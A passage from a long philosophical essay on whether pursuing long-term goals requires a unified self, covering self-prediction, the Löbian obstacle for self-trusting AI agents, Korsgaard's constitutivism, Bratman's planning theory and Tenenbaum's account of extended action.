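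The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained had a similar weakness. It gave a forced checkmate the full score, which is correct only if the player goes on to deliver the mate. The network needed Stockfish to finish some of the games it was winning, and the professor could likewise look for a co-author. He could also promise to pay the editor a painful sum for every week he is late. If that promise raised the chance to 80 per cent, accepting would be worth 8, minus whatever he expected to pay.

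The professor doesn't need a self-image to make his forecast. An editor could make the same forecast after counting the professor's last ten promises and finding that he kept three. Declining is the better choice whether the professor finds that number shameful or funny.

Knowing too much about a choice can get in the way while one is still making it. Suppose that an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and wants only money. A common way to evaluate taking the $10 is to calculate how much money the agent should expect if it does, which involves dividing by the probability that it will. If the agent already knows that it will take the $5, that probability is zero and the result is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant call this the five-and-ten problem. If the agent were slightly unsure of its choice, it would get an answer, though perhaps a misleading one if only a malfunction could lead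 it to take the $10. A planner therefore needs to know a good deal about what it will do later, but it must still be able to consider actions that it won't take.

### Trusting a later self that shares the goal

The professor distrusts his later self because he expects it to be lazy. An agent can have trouble trusting its later self even when both have exactly the same goal. Suppose a machine will control a reservoir above a town for a century, and it opens a gate only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that the town won't flood. Next year's version will have the same goal, axioms and rule, plus another year of rainfall records. Can today's version approve of letting that later version make next year's decisions?

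Today's machine can't check those decisions one by one because they will depend on rain that hasn't fallen. Long-term plans normally leave some decisions for later. Someone driving to a new city plans the route and trusts her later self with the smaller choices along the way. The researchers Fallenstein and Soares call this kind of trust Vingean reflection. The agent relies on its later self to pursue their shared goals intelligently, without knowing exactly what it will do. An agent could instead decide in advance how to respond to everything it might learn, an approach known as updatelessness, but then its earlier, less informed self has to do all the planning.

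The machine knows that its successor will open a gate only after proving that this is safe. So it needs to get from "my successor has proved that this is safe" to "this is safe". Since the two share their axioms, it has to prove, for every possible use of the gates, that if the axioms prove that use safe, then it is safe. The logician Löb showed in 1955 that a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only if it can already prove P, so the machine can't do this for every use.

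The proof is short. Let P be the claim that opening every gate at once is safe, and suppose the machine can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P is true". The machine can then reason as follows. Suppose L is provable. Then it is also provable that L is provable. Together these imply P, so P is provable, and by the first assumption P is true. Hence, if L is provable, P is true. This is equivalent to L, so the machine has proved L. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

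The argument works for any statement P. If a machine could prove that its own proofs are trustworthy on every question, it could also prove that every action is safe, including the ones that would flood the town. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this difficulty in their 2013 work on tiling agents. LessWrong's *tiling agents* explains that an agent tiles itself when it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn, and calls the failure of trust between versions the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle applies to an agent's own future as well as to its successors. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference, for an agent inside its world, between building a successor that shares its goals and keeping its own goals the same.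 Goal preservation gives the reservoir machine a reason to build a successor like itself, but the likeness doesn't let it prove that the successor's reasoning is sound. A self-image such as "I am a careful controller" wouldn't help either, because it doesn't prove anything about floods.

Löb's theorem also makes the five-and-ten problem worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that searches for proofs about what it would get from each note. It takes the $5 if it can prove that the $5 pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. If the program found a proof of the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing", it would take the $5. The sentence would then be true, because in standard logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, and the program didn't take the $10. The program can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that the sentence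 is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem it can then prove the sentence itself, so it takes the $5. More computing time doesn't correct the mistake, because the program makes it only when it has enough time to find the proof.

There are several partial ways around the obstacle. A system can often prove that a system with weaker axioms is sound, so the reservoir machine could approve a successor that can prove slightly less than it can. If it began with a hundred layers of extra axioms, it could allow for a hundred generations, but each would be a weaker reasoner than the last, when a machine that learns should be getting stronger.

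*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then only has to accept particular conclusions, which is easier than vouching in advance for every conclusion the second agent might reach. This works for an adviser, but a later self is harder to supervise because the earlier self is no longer there to approve what it does. For successors that do act, the paper also proposes a solution that relies on a nonstandard way of reasoning about what an agent may assert.

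Others change the logic. The proof above relies on three principles about the machine: it can combine what it has proved, it can prove that it has proved something, and it can prove whatever follows from the rules of the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief contain the same three principles and become inconsistent once they allow sentences like L. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on one of these logics. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the inconsistency and are meant to remain plausible accounts of human knowledge and belief.

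A planner may also be able to give up certainty. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probabilistic reflection, in which a system assigns probabilities to claims about its own probabilities, as a partial solution to the obstacle. The paper's own construction requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a system that estimates quantities from informal arguments instead of proofs could plausibly trust itself, although nobody yet has a clear picture of how such a system would work. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) describes a toy program that accepts successors it can prove safe but can't prove itself safe, and shows that a small change to the set-up restores its self-trust.

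None of these gives a planner a full guarantee about its own future reasoning. Demski and Garrabrant reported in 2019 that the results covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good-enough outcome. *Seeking Collaborators*, an outline of research on tiling, names self-trust as the bottleneck in preventing harmful self-modification. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* still treats full certification of a successor as impossible, and says that this and two other limits on self-improvement all arise because systems lack a complete enough description of how they function. That explanation doesn't seem to fit the Löbian obstacle very well, because the proof would still hold if the reservoir machine had a perfect copy of its own program.

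The obstacle may matter less than it seems, because it stops an agent that acts only on proof, and people don't act only on proof. If the student has studied on 41 of the last 50 Tuesdays, she can reasonably expect to study on the next one. One can also accept the theorem but deny that it applies. The machine already acts on its own proofs without first proving that they are trustworthy, and it could treat its successor's proofs the same way. This policy is coherent, but the machine would not have justified it by its own standard, and a town that wanted a guarantee before handing over the gates would still not have one.

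Trusting a later self without any basis also causes a problem, which Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, and any day will do. If it trusts its later self, it can reason every morning that tomorrow's self will press the button, and so leave it alone. Tomorrow's self reasons the same way, so the agent never presses the button, even though its goal never changes and it is never lazy.

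### Tagging one object as "self"

A planner also has to know which of the things in its model is itself. A planner might have a perfect map of a factory with two identical robot arms, only one of which carries out its commands. Until it knows which arm is its own, it can't plan to pick anything up. It could send a command and watch which arm moves, but that would add a fact about itself to the map.

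Kaj Sotala (2013), in *An attempt to dissolve subjective expectation and personal identity*, argued that human planning depends on a tag of this kind. On his account, two systems guide our behaviour. The older one works something like a reinforcement learner, which repeats what has brought it reward, and it predicts what this organism will experience. The newer one builds abstract models of the world. The older system still has most of the control, perhaps because abstract reasoning goes wrong so easily. Since it compares expected experiences, it needs a way to pick out whose experiences to predict. Sotala adopted a simpler wording of the idea from a commenter called Giles. If a designer added a planner to a reinforcement learner, the planner's model would have to tag one of its objects as "self", or the learner couldn't specify what the planner should optimise.

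Sotala describes a person choosing between computer games and studying, who decides by comparing what he will experience tonight with what he will experience in the long run. If he had no notion of which future person was him, he would have nothing to compare. Sotala suggests that the person would then fall back on habit while his brain rebuilt the missing notion. As evidence for the rebuilding, Sotala cites a friend who said that meditation had let him switch off the sense of being someone who has experiences, or attach it to a flower vase. The friend's feeling of having a self later returned, and he seemed to behave much like anyone else. This is one man's report about himself, and Sotala told a commenter that the theory was "just logic so far".

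Several commenters thought that preferences were enough for pursuing long-term goals, without any belief in personal identity. One of them, Vaniver, said that his optimisation programs ran "just fine" without a sense of identity. The user gives such a program an objective, variables and constraints, and it runs until it has an answer. Sotala replied that he had meant only the kind of long-term optimisation that human brains carry out. He granted that someone could decide to minimise suffering in the world and calculate how to do it without referring to herself, but he doubted that she could get herself to act on the result unless she also engaged the older system.

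The commenter someonewrongonthenet described living without a belief in a lasting self. He thinks of himself as existing only for the present moment, after which a new being will appear with most of his memories. He wants that being and the one after it to be happy, and he acts accordingly. Another commenter, Elithrion, held that a person can give up the continuity of the self and still have preferences about what happens. DanArmak objected that thinking takes time, so a self with no duration could not have thoughts or wants. That seems right, but it shows only that a self has to last as long as a thought, not that it has to last the three years it takes to earn a degree.

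Both sides can be largely right because they are discussing different things. The man who cares about his successors has given up a theory of persistence, but he still needs to know which body he is feeding and which bed his successor will wake up in, so he keeps the tag. Abram Demski, commenting on Sotala's essay, thought that even a planner with no reinforcement learner attached would need one, because it has to connect its sensors and controls to particular objects in its model. Vaniver's programs can do without one only because somebody else has already connected their outputs to the world. Like the dot that marks the user's location on a phone map, the tag is useful when it is accurate, but it isn't a standard that anyone tries to live up to.

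### From a boundary to an identity

A more ambitious argument holds that any agent able to cope with a changing or hostile world must have a self. It draws on biology and economics, and its premises are roughly these:

1. In a changing or hostile world, a fixed plan fails, because conditions shift and opponents learn to exploit it. The agent has to keep thinking.
2. Thinking costs time and energy, so the agent has to decide what to think about and when. Only an "I" that bears the costs and enjoys the benefits can weigh them.
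3. An agent consists of simpler parts that could work against one another. They stay together only if the whole makes cooperation cheap and penalises the parts that defect.
4. An agent that lasts must therefore keep up a boundary between itself and everything else.
5. Keeping up such a boundary is what having a self amounts to.

Good examples support the third premise. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because hiring someone for a year is cheaper than negotiating a new contract for every task. The biologists Chris Fields and Michael Levin suggest that cells joined into bodies because a cell surrounded by copies of itself has a more predictable environment. Firms dismiss people who work against them, and the immune system kills many cells that turn cancerous.

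The second premise is weaker. A chess engine playing against a clock can spend longer on difficult positions and move quickly in easy ones. To do this well, it needs the number of seconds left and an estimate of whether more searching is likely to change its move, but it doesn't have to represent itself as the one who will lose on time.

The fourth premise is about what lasts, and a goal can outlast the agents that pursue it. A worker bee usually dies after stinging a mammal, and the colony she defended carries on. The colony may be the real agent, and it may keep up a boundary of its own. Even then, an individual can serve a long-term goal without preserving herself, as long as something larger replaces her.

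The last premise has a more serious problem. A bacterium maintains a boundary all its life, keeps its internal ion concentration steady, and moves toward better conditions. If this is enough for a self, then robust agents may well need selves, but the word now covers organisms with no brain and no self-image they could act against. Defenders of the argument often say that the self is the process of self-maintenance and not any particular form it takes, so a caterpillar can become a butterfly and still be itself. A self-consistent identity is nearly the opposite, because it requires a self-image that stays much the same, and the caterpillar keeps almost nothing that such an image could describe.

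An agent has to distinguish what it does from what happens to it. If a lamp goes out when the student touches the switch, she needs to know whether she turned it off or the power failed, or she will learn the wrong lesson about switches. Her self-model therefore has to include the boundary between her actions and outside events. An agent that draws this boundary correctly and predicts itself well may still fail to keep a commitment.

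Identity might instead be whatever pattern an agent keeps returning to. A toy model of this idea lists every combination of the agent's internal state and the state of its surroundings, along with the chance of moving from each combination to each of the others. Some patterns of probability, called motivational orbits, keep their shape over time. Under standard mathematical conditions, one of them persists at full strength and the rest fade away. The orbits represent competing subagents, and the surviving one represents the agent's coherent identity.

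Suppose the student has a 90 per cent chance of studying on any evening if she studied the evening before, and a 70 per cent chance if she didn't. If she takes tonight off, her chances of studying on the next three evenings are 70, 84 and 86.8 per cent. If she studies tonight, they are 90, 88 and 87.6 per cent. Either way, her chances approach 87.5 per cent, and the gap from that figure shrinks to a fifth of its size each evening. An observer who knew these numbers could predict her behaviour next month without knowing what she did tonight.

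The pattern that fades is only the difference that tonight makes, a slightly higher chance of an evening off and a correspondingly lower chance of study, which is hardly a rival subagent. The same arithmetic would apply to a town where sunny days tend to follow sunny days. The weather there returns to its usual mix after every storm without having a goal, so her return to the settled pattern doesn't show that it is "who she really is".

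Many long-term plans depend on self-location and on reasonably good forecasts of one's own behaviour. Professor Procrastinate has both. He knows which member of the department he is, his habits are as regular as anyone's, and he knows he has a 30 per cent chance of writing the review. He might still wish he were a man who kept his promises, but his forecast would be just as accurate if he didn't care.

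## Does acting over time require a unified self, or only plans?

Professor Procrastinate accurately predicts what his later self will do, but he treats that self much like an unreliable colleague. Korsgaard argues that people could not act if they treated their whole future this way. Her argument, which began as a reply to Derek Parfit, is the best-known case for the constitutive claim that acting over time requires a unified identity.

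### Parfit's challenge and Korsgaard's reply

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that no deep fact makes someone the same person from one year to the next. He thought a person's existence consists only of a brain, a body, and a series of connected physical and mental events, just as a nation's existence consists only of its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. Some of his evidence came from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In certain experiments, each half seems unaware of what the other is doing, which is hard to explain if a single inner self has all of a person's experiences. Parfit wrote that his life had seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and that the walls disappeared when he stopped believing in a deeper self, a change he found liberating.

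His conclusion also raises an awkward question for the chemistry student. If no deep fact links her to the woman who will graduate, why should she give up her evenings for that woman? As Korsgaard reads him, Parfit thinks the answer should depend on metaphysics, so that the student should treat a future person's desires as her own only if she has some metaphysical reason to think that person is her. Korsgaard accepts his metaphysics for the sake of argument but denies that it settles the question. Her reply has three premises:

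1. A person has only one body to act with, so she has to settle the conflicts among her motives.
2. When she chooses, she has to think of herself as something that stands apart from her desires and decides which of them to act on.
3. Most of what people choose to do takes time and makes sense only as part of a longer project, so she has to identify with whoever will carry the project on.

Korsgaard concludes that each of us has to regard herself as one continuing agent. She thinks each of us is one person because we have one life to lead, although people normally assume the reverse.

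Like Kant, Korsgaard separates explaining an action from deciding on it. A scientist could describe everything the student does as the effect of earlier causes, without mentioning a unified agent. But the student can't decide how to spend Tuesday evening by working out what her brain will do. While she is deciding, she has to think of the decision as hers to make. Korsgaard's conclusion is about what people have to assume when they decide, and she doesn't claim that a scientist would find a unified self.

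The premise about the body is hard to deny. Korsgaard asks what would happen if the two halves of someone's brain disagreed and each sent its own orders to the limbs. Something like this happened to one patient, who went to hug his wife with one arm and pushed her away with the other. But conflicts can end without a self that settles them. The committee of Ruth and Sam settled its conflicts with vetoes, and tossing a coin would also work. Korsgaard grants that having one body isn't enough for unity over time, because the body could house a series of agents, each unified only for the moment. Having one body means the student has to do one thing on Tuesday evening and one thing on Wednesday evening, but it doesn't make the two fit together.

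The premise about choosing describes how deliberation seems from the inside. Korsgaard admits that the strongest desire may in fact determine every choice. But a student torn between cards and the problem sheet looks for reasons to choose one, rather than waiting to see which desire prevails. Even if she goes with the stronger desire, she has counted its strength as a reason and not simply been moved by it. Korsgaard infers that the student must have some principle or way of choosing that she regards as her own.

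This does seem true of people while they are deliberating, but it doesn't follow that they need the same principle tomorrow. Someone who decided on Monday by asking what would be most fun, and on Tuesday by asking what would please her mother, would have stood apart from her desires both times.

The argument therefore depends mainly on the premise about projects. Careers and friendships take years, and Korsgaard points out that even a trivial action takes the agent some way into the future. If a student copies out a reaction mechanism tonight because she thinks of herself as someone taking a degree, she already identifies with a person who will be sitting in lectures next spring. Korsgaard concludes that nobody can say clearly what a merely present self would be.

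One might reply that the student only has to expect somebody to carry on, as the first runner in a relay race expects the second to take the baton. Korsgaard accepts that people often act in groups and that there are agents of different sizes. But she thinks that, with current technology, the human body is the basic unit of action, and that its parts need to work as one even more urgently than people who share a territory do.

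### From acting to being unified

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard makes the much more ambitious claim that a person has to unite the parts of her mind before she can act as a whole. Korsgaard calls this work self-constitution. *¿Son la moralidad y la identidad personal productos de la autoconstitución?* (Rudy Hiller, 2013) explains that the book starts from a contrast between people and other animals. When a cat sees a mouse move, its instincts make it hunt. A person who wants a hamburger can notice that she wants it and ask whether to eat it. Once she can ask this, her mind is divided into parts that she has to reunite, the desire and the principle by which she judges it, such as a resolution to lose weight.

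The principles of practical reason are the rules for doing this work, much as grammar provides the rules for speaking Spanish. Unlike speaking Spanish, acting is unavoidable, because choosing not to act is still a choice. Korsgaard concludes that these principles bind everyone, and she argues that they include the moral law.

Korsgaard's account already limits the constitutive claim, because only self-conscious agents have to build their own unity. She counts cats as agents too, but instinct unifies a cat without any effort from the cat.

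Korsgaard also argues that someone who identified only with her particular impulses, and with no general principle, would not be an agent but a mere heap of impulses. Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, asks why a person can't instead identify with a desire, such as the desire to act on some other desire. He uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a mother who concludes that she has better reasons to give her child up for adoption than to keep it. When it's time to sign the papers, she can't bring herself to do it, and she sides with her wish to keep the child. She still thinks the reasons favor adoption, and she isn't following a rule about what mothers should do or about any other child she might have, yet the decision seems to be entirely hers.

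Korsgaard could answer that the mother might step back from this desire and come to see it as one more force inside her. But as Garnett points out, the mother could step back from a principle in the same way.

Korsgaard also has to explain how anyone could act badly if following the principles of practical reason is what makes someone an agent. She answers that agents can be defective. A house with a leaking roof is still a house, and a person whose principles unify her poorly is still an agent, up to a point. Her example is Jeremy, a college student who sits down to study for an exam but feels restless and goes for a walk. He sees an interesting book in a shop window and goes in to look for it, but before he finds it he meets a friend, who takes him to a bar. The noise gives him a headache, so he leaves before his beer arrives, and by the time he gets home he is in too much pain to study.

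Jeremy seems like someone who would never finish a degree. Korsgaard thinks his trouble is that he lacks unity, since each impulse undoes the one before. Garnett disagrees, arguing that Jeremy has a principle, which is to do whatever he most wants at the time, and that he followed it all evening. A better person could have had the same evening. If the book had been a rare edition he had been trying to find for his father, and he had been in love with the friend, he would have had three serious projects that happened to conflict.

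Jeremy lacks a lasting commitment to any particular end, such as passing the examination. But Korsgaard can't say that unity consists in such commitment, because she thinks a tyrant who pursues power single-mindedly is even less unified than Jeremy. Such a tyrant might be very good at pursuing long-term goals. The unity Korsgaard values in *Self-Constitution* must therefore be different from whatever enables people to complete a three-year degree.

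Garnett thinks that much of the trouble comes from the word "unity". The architect Frank Gehry designed his own house so that its parts would clash, but it is still one house. Republican constitutions deliberately divide power among different bodies, and this doesn't make them defective. An agent may need some kind of unity to act, but Korsgaard has to show that it is the kind her principles provide. Otherwise people might be more or less unified, as they are more or less imaginative, and the less unified ones would still be agents.

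Korsgaard discusses Parfit's case of a young Russian nobleman whose commitment has to last for decades. He is a socialist and plans to give the land he will inherit to the peasants, but he expects to become more conservative with age. He signs a contract that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to. Korsgaard says that he fails as an agent because he is at war with himself, treating his later reasons as obstacles rather than as reasons. Garnett replies that even a perfectly virtuous person might take similar precautions if she learned that she was going to lose her moral sense. Even if Korsgaard is right that the nobleman fails as an agent, his plan will probably still get the land to the peasants.

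Rudy Hiller instead objects that Korsgaard confuses practical identity with personal identity. A practical identity is a role or description, such as being a son or a firefighter, that gives a person reasons to act. It is close to a self-image, and someone can lose it without ceasing to exist. So even if people need practical identities to act, that would not show what makes them the same person over time.

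### Why care about being an agent?

Even if Korsgaard is right that acting requires people to constitute themselves as unified agents, someone might still ask why she should be an agent. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, imagines a "shmagent", a being very like an agent that lacks whatever aim is essential to agency. If Korsgaard tells it that its movements aren't actions because it doesn't aim at self-constitution, it can answer that it is happy with "shmactions". Enoch argues that the rules of agency have no authority over anyone who has no reason to be an agent, just as the rules of chess have no authority over someone who has no reason to play. He adds that the definition of an agent can't supply a reason to be one.

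A common reply is that nobody can step outside agency the way a player can walk away from a chessboard. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, observes that anyone who plays chess, or takes up any other activity, is already acting. A person who asks whether she has reason to be an agent is weighing reasons, which is what agents do. She can leave agency for a while by taking a sleeping pill, but taking it on purpose is itself an exercise of agency. Ferrero grants that some beings are indifferent to agency, and that one of them might happen to make the same sounds as the shmagent's speech, but it would no more be making an argument than a parrot reciting the same words.

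Enoch suggests that the shmagent could instead take part half-heartedly and under protest, just as a man with a gun to his head might move chess pieces in all the right ways without caring whether he won. Ferrero answers that this man is only pretending to play chess, whereas someone who pretends to act really is acting.

Ferrero concedes that his reply disarms the shmagent without refuting it. He also leaves open whether any particular rules follow from the nature of agency, and this matters for goals that take years. The agency he has in mind is the capacity to act on what one takes to be reasons and to ask for and give reasons, which someone could do for only ten minutes. If the student asks why her choices on Tuesday should fit the ones she made on Sunday, she is asking for a reason and so is an agent, but asking doesn't commit her to being unified for three years. Ferrero allows that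 critics can still use shmagents to challenge a particular conception of agency, and a conception that includes unity over time seems open to that challenge.

Other defenders of views like Korsgaard's reply to Enoch differently. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers on both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's rules comes from. According to *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, the nature of agency can give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. Either argument could succeed without showing that long-term goals require an identity, because each defends the authority of whatever is essential to agency without establishing that unity over time is essential.

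### Plans that connect one day to the next

Michael Bratman (2017) has a rival account of what connects a person's actions over time. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, he tries to explain self-governance without assuming a self that stands behind a person's attitudes and directs them. He begins with plans. When the student decides to specialise in organic chemistry, she settles a question that she would otherwise face every term. Her plan is partial, so she still has to choose a laboratory course, but it rules out some options, such as a winter job in the Alps. She usually has good reason not to reopen the question, because rethinking it would take time and she might do it badly when tired.

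The student's plan for today also usually refers back to what she planned earlier and forward to what she will do later. By carrying it out, she creates some of the psychological continuity that many philosophers think makes someone the same person over time. This continuity comes from planning, so she doesn't need a unified self before she can plan. It also doesn't require every plan to survive. Bratman describes a law student who switches from criminal law to tort law but is still carrying out a plan to earn a law degree.

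For Bratman, governing oneself over time takes more than getting what one planned. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast to hear the Sirens safely. His plan worked, but he was not governing himself while they sang. To do that, he would have had to act on his own standpoint at the time, a reasonably coherent set of values, policies and plans that makes clear where he stands. His intentions at different times would also have had to connect in the right way.

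Bratman models this connection on people who act together. If two friends paint a house together, each intends that they paint it partly because the other intends it too. They coordinate the details, and each expects that they will finish if neither gives up. Similarly, the student intends on Sunday to do the problem sheet on Tuesday, and expects to do it because she will still intend to then. On Tuesday she follows through on that intention, using the notes she set aside for it. The comparison isn't perfect, because on Tuesday she can't influence her earlier self. But when a cathedral takes several generations to build, the last masons can't influence the first ones either, and they still build it together.

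The cathedral suggests a weaker version of Korsgaard's premise about projects. The first masons have to lay foundations that later masons can use and rely on them to finish the building, but they don't have to think of themselves as the people who will finish it.

### When the student sees no new reason to continue

Suppose the student was offered places to study chemistry and to train as a nurse at the same time. She values both understanding things and looking after people, and she can't say that either matters more. She chose chemistry. Halfway through her second year, she has learned nothing new about either career and sees no new reason to continue. Does her earlier decision itself give her a reason to continue?

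In practice, her decision has changed her situation. She needs another year and a half to finish the chemistry degree, and retraining as a nurse would take longer. Bratman calls this a snowball effect, and it gives her an ordinary reason to stay. To find out whether the decision itself has any force, we need a case without such effects. Suppose she has not started either course, both offers are open until Friday, and she would lose nothing by changing her mind. On Monday she decides on chemistry. On Tuesday, with no new reason, she feels like choosing nursing.

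Many philosophers doubt that the student's decision on Monday gives her any reason to resist. Their worry, known as bootstrapping, is that a decision can't create a reason by itself. If it could, she could make counting the tiles on the library ceiling worthwhile just by deciding to do it.

Bratman discusses a similar case from Jean-Paul Sartre. A young man has to choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French, and he can't compare the values on the two sides. He decides to stay, but later reconsiders and decides to fight. Both decisions express something he values, so he governs himself each time. But Bratman argues that by switching, the young man governs himself less *over* time than he would have if he had stayed.

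Why should the young man care about that? Bratman proposes that an agent who governs herself over time normally has that self-governance as one of her ends, perhaps without realising it. He rejects the suggestion that people simply value being steadfast, which he thinks would amount to a bare concern for keeping one's mind tidy. His proposal offers a way around the bootstrapping worry, because the decision affects which option would serve an end the agent already has, rather than creating a reason out of nothing. A promise can work in a similar way for someone who cares about keeping her word.

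The same end can help people resist temptation. Suppose a man resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party. He knows that by evening he will think it better to have more, and that he would regret doing so afterwards. At the party, he seems able to keep his resolution only by acting against his own judgement. But if he cares enough about governing his life over time, this concern can change his judgement at the party, so that having only one drink seems better to him.

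Bratman doesn't think it supports keeping every resolution. In the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, someone can earn a large reward by deciding today to drink a disgusting toxin later. He receives the reward before he is due to drink, and he keeps it whether or not he drinks. Bratman says that once he has the money, he should not drink the toxin because he decided to, since he would look back on drinking it with regret, whereas the man at the party would not regret having stopped at one drink. A person who governs himself has to act in line with his later attitudes as well as his earlier ones.

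This gives the student a fairly weak reason to stick with chemistry on Tuesday. Bratman accepts that other concerns can outweigh the aim of governing oneself over time, and that two options can remain impossible to compare even when one gains an advantage. If she lacks this aim, his account gives her no reason of this kind to stick with her decision. If she has it, it is something she wants, so we can ask whether it has more authority than her other desires. The philosopher David Velleman traces a similar pull toward carrying out past intentions to people's intellectual drives. At most, the aim of governing herself gives her a very thin self-image, because she could do so as a chemist, as a nurse, or as someone who left chemistry for a good reason.

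### One long action instead of a series of choices

Sergio Tenenbaum thinks that people can pursue ends over time without any special requirement to stick to earlier intentions. His *Precis of rational powers in action* (2023) starts with actions that take time and have somewhat vague ends, such as baking a cake. A baker might turn on the oven, whip the eggs, listen to the radio for a while, and then measure the flour. She is baking a cake the whole time, although listening to the radio doesn't help. Baking the cake still limits what she can do in the gaps, so if a friend calls to ask for help moving house, she has to say no.

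No single moment of listening to the radio determines whether the baker ends up with an acceptable cake. But if she always prefers to listen a moment longer, and always acts on that preference, she will never finish the cake. Tenenbaum concludes that she may go back to baking even when she would rather listen, and that she has to do this often enough to bake the cake, though there is no particular moment when she has to.

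Taking a degree has the same structure. The student can skip any one of her 450 evenings of work, but she has to study on enough of them, and there is no exact number at which she has skipped too many. She may also study on an evening when she would rather play cards. Her choice could therefore be reasonable every evening even though her conduct over the three years is unreasonable. *Rational Powers in Action II*, a blog post on the theory, contrasts this with views that make what is rational at one time depend on the agent's earlier attitudes. On Tenenbaum's view, we have to judge how well the student pursues her degree over the whole period.

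He defends this with the philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer. A scientist permanently attaches an electric shock device to a woman and pays her $100,000 each time she turns it up one setting. She can never turn it down. She can hardly feel the difference between one setting and the next, so every increase seems worth the money. But after fifty increases she would have $5 million and might be in such agony that she would gladly give it all back. The puzzle is when she should stop.

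According to Tenenbaum, decision theory implies that there must be a last setting at which the self-torturer may stop, which he finds very implausible. Suppose that she isn't wearing the device but has a bad back that hurts exactly as much as that setting would, and someone makes her a one-time offer of $100,000 to make the pain imperceptibly worse. Accepting seems perfectly reasonable, yet accepting the same small increase is supposed to be irrational when she is wearing the device. Tenenbaum thinks that she only has to stop while her pain is still acceptable, and that there is no exact setting at which she must.

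If Tenenbaum is right, a theory of rationality doesn't need special rules for intentions about the future. The student has to take sufficient means to her ends and avoid pursuing ends that exclude one another. If she wavers between chemistry and nursing until Friday, she apparently does nothing wrong, as long as she settles on one in time. In *Minimalism about Intention*, Tenenbaum argues more generally that theories of practical rationality should give intentions a much smaller role and return the main role to actions. Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, describes a related view held by the philosopher John Broome. On this view, intentions settle what people will do later, but rational pressures on their attitudes at each moment can explain how.

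Tenenbaum says that an ideally rational novelist would simply write on enough days, but that human beings often need a more specific policy, such as writing 2,000 words a week. The student's timetable of five evenings a week is such a policy, and Bratman would call it a plan. He and Tenenbaum can agree that she should have one, but they disagree about whether dropping it for no reason would be a fault in itself.

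Following Tenenbaum's rules doesn't guarantee that anyone will achieve much. He imagines two cowards who set out to find the Holy Grail and learn that a murderous rabbit is in the way. One keeps the goal but never dares to go further, so she fails to take the means to her end. The other abandons the goal at once. She breaks no rule, since people may give up their ends, but if she does this whenever she is frightened, she will never achieve anything dangerous. Tenenbaum counts this as a vice because it limits her power to pursue whatever ends she might have. She lacks courage. A more stable picture of herself might help, but not if she pictured herself as a coward.

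### How strong an identity the argument supports

Korsgaard could still ask what makes the student's evenings parts of one long action, instead of hundreds of short ones that happen to produce a degree. Tenenbaum can answer that she works on all of them for the sake of the same end. This is close to Korsgaard's view in 1989, when she argued that having one life to lead makes someone one person. On either view, the student doesn't have to be a unified agent before she starts her degree, because she can become one by pursuing it.

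Korsgaard thinks Parfit should have compared a person to a state, not a nation. In her sense, a nation is a group of people with a shared history and traditions. They become a state when they adopt a way of settling conflicts, making decisions and planning for the future together. This kind of unity is demanding, but it is a way of deciding, not a description the citizens have to live up to. A state can change many of its policies and still be the same state.

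Korsgaard's account also allows a person to change a great deal. Philosophers often test ideas about identity by imagining a surgeon who alters someone's memories or character. Korsgaard suggests that the person in these stories seems lost partly because somebody else makes the change. If a coward decides to take a drug that will make her brave, she can remain the same person in the sense that matters to Korsgaard, even if the drug changes her greatly. Thomas Nagel imagines people who have themselves copied into new matter every year after they turn thirty. Korsgaard would count them as continuing persons too, because they can still carry out plans and keep up their friendships.

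Korsgaard is still right that people who deliberate about long projects need some way of settling what to do, and have to count on someone to take the later steps. In a project like a degree, that is nearly always the person who began it. The student therefore needs a self-model that includes her future, which may be possible even for the people Galen Strawson calls Episodic, who have little sense of a lasting self. But her self-image can change a great deal. She could begin her degree as a shy girl who wants to please her mother, spend three years trying to become more independent, and graduate as a confident woman who no longer asks her mother's opinion. On Korsgaard's own account, she would have been one agent throughout.

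## Identity as an agreement between present and future selves

Even if the student remains one agent for three years, her preferences may still reverse whenever a card game starts, keeping her from her desk. Korsgaard's argument offers no remedy for that, but the instrumental claim does. In its best-developed form, it holds that an agent prone to preference reversals can keep to a plan by treating each choice as a test of what kind of agent it is. Skipping one evening of study would do the student almost no harm, but if she learned from it that she is the sort of person who skips evenings, she might not finish her degree.

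Economists model this as a game whose players are the student on Monday, the student on Tuesday, and so on. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) reviews the mathematics of such games and uses the name "intrapersonal equilibrium" for the consistent planning that Strotz described, in which an agent foresees what her later selves will do and acts accordingly. Such an equilibrium can be bad for the agent. If the student is sure that she will skip studying every evening from tomorrow on, studying tonight is pointless, so she skips tonight as well, and she fails her degree as a result of doing what she correctly predicted. The instrumental claim is about how she might reach a better equilibrium.

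### Personal rules

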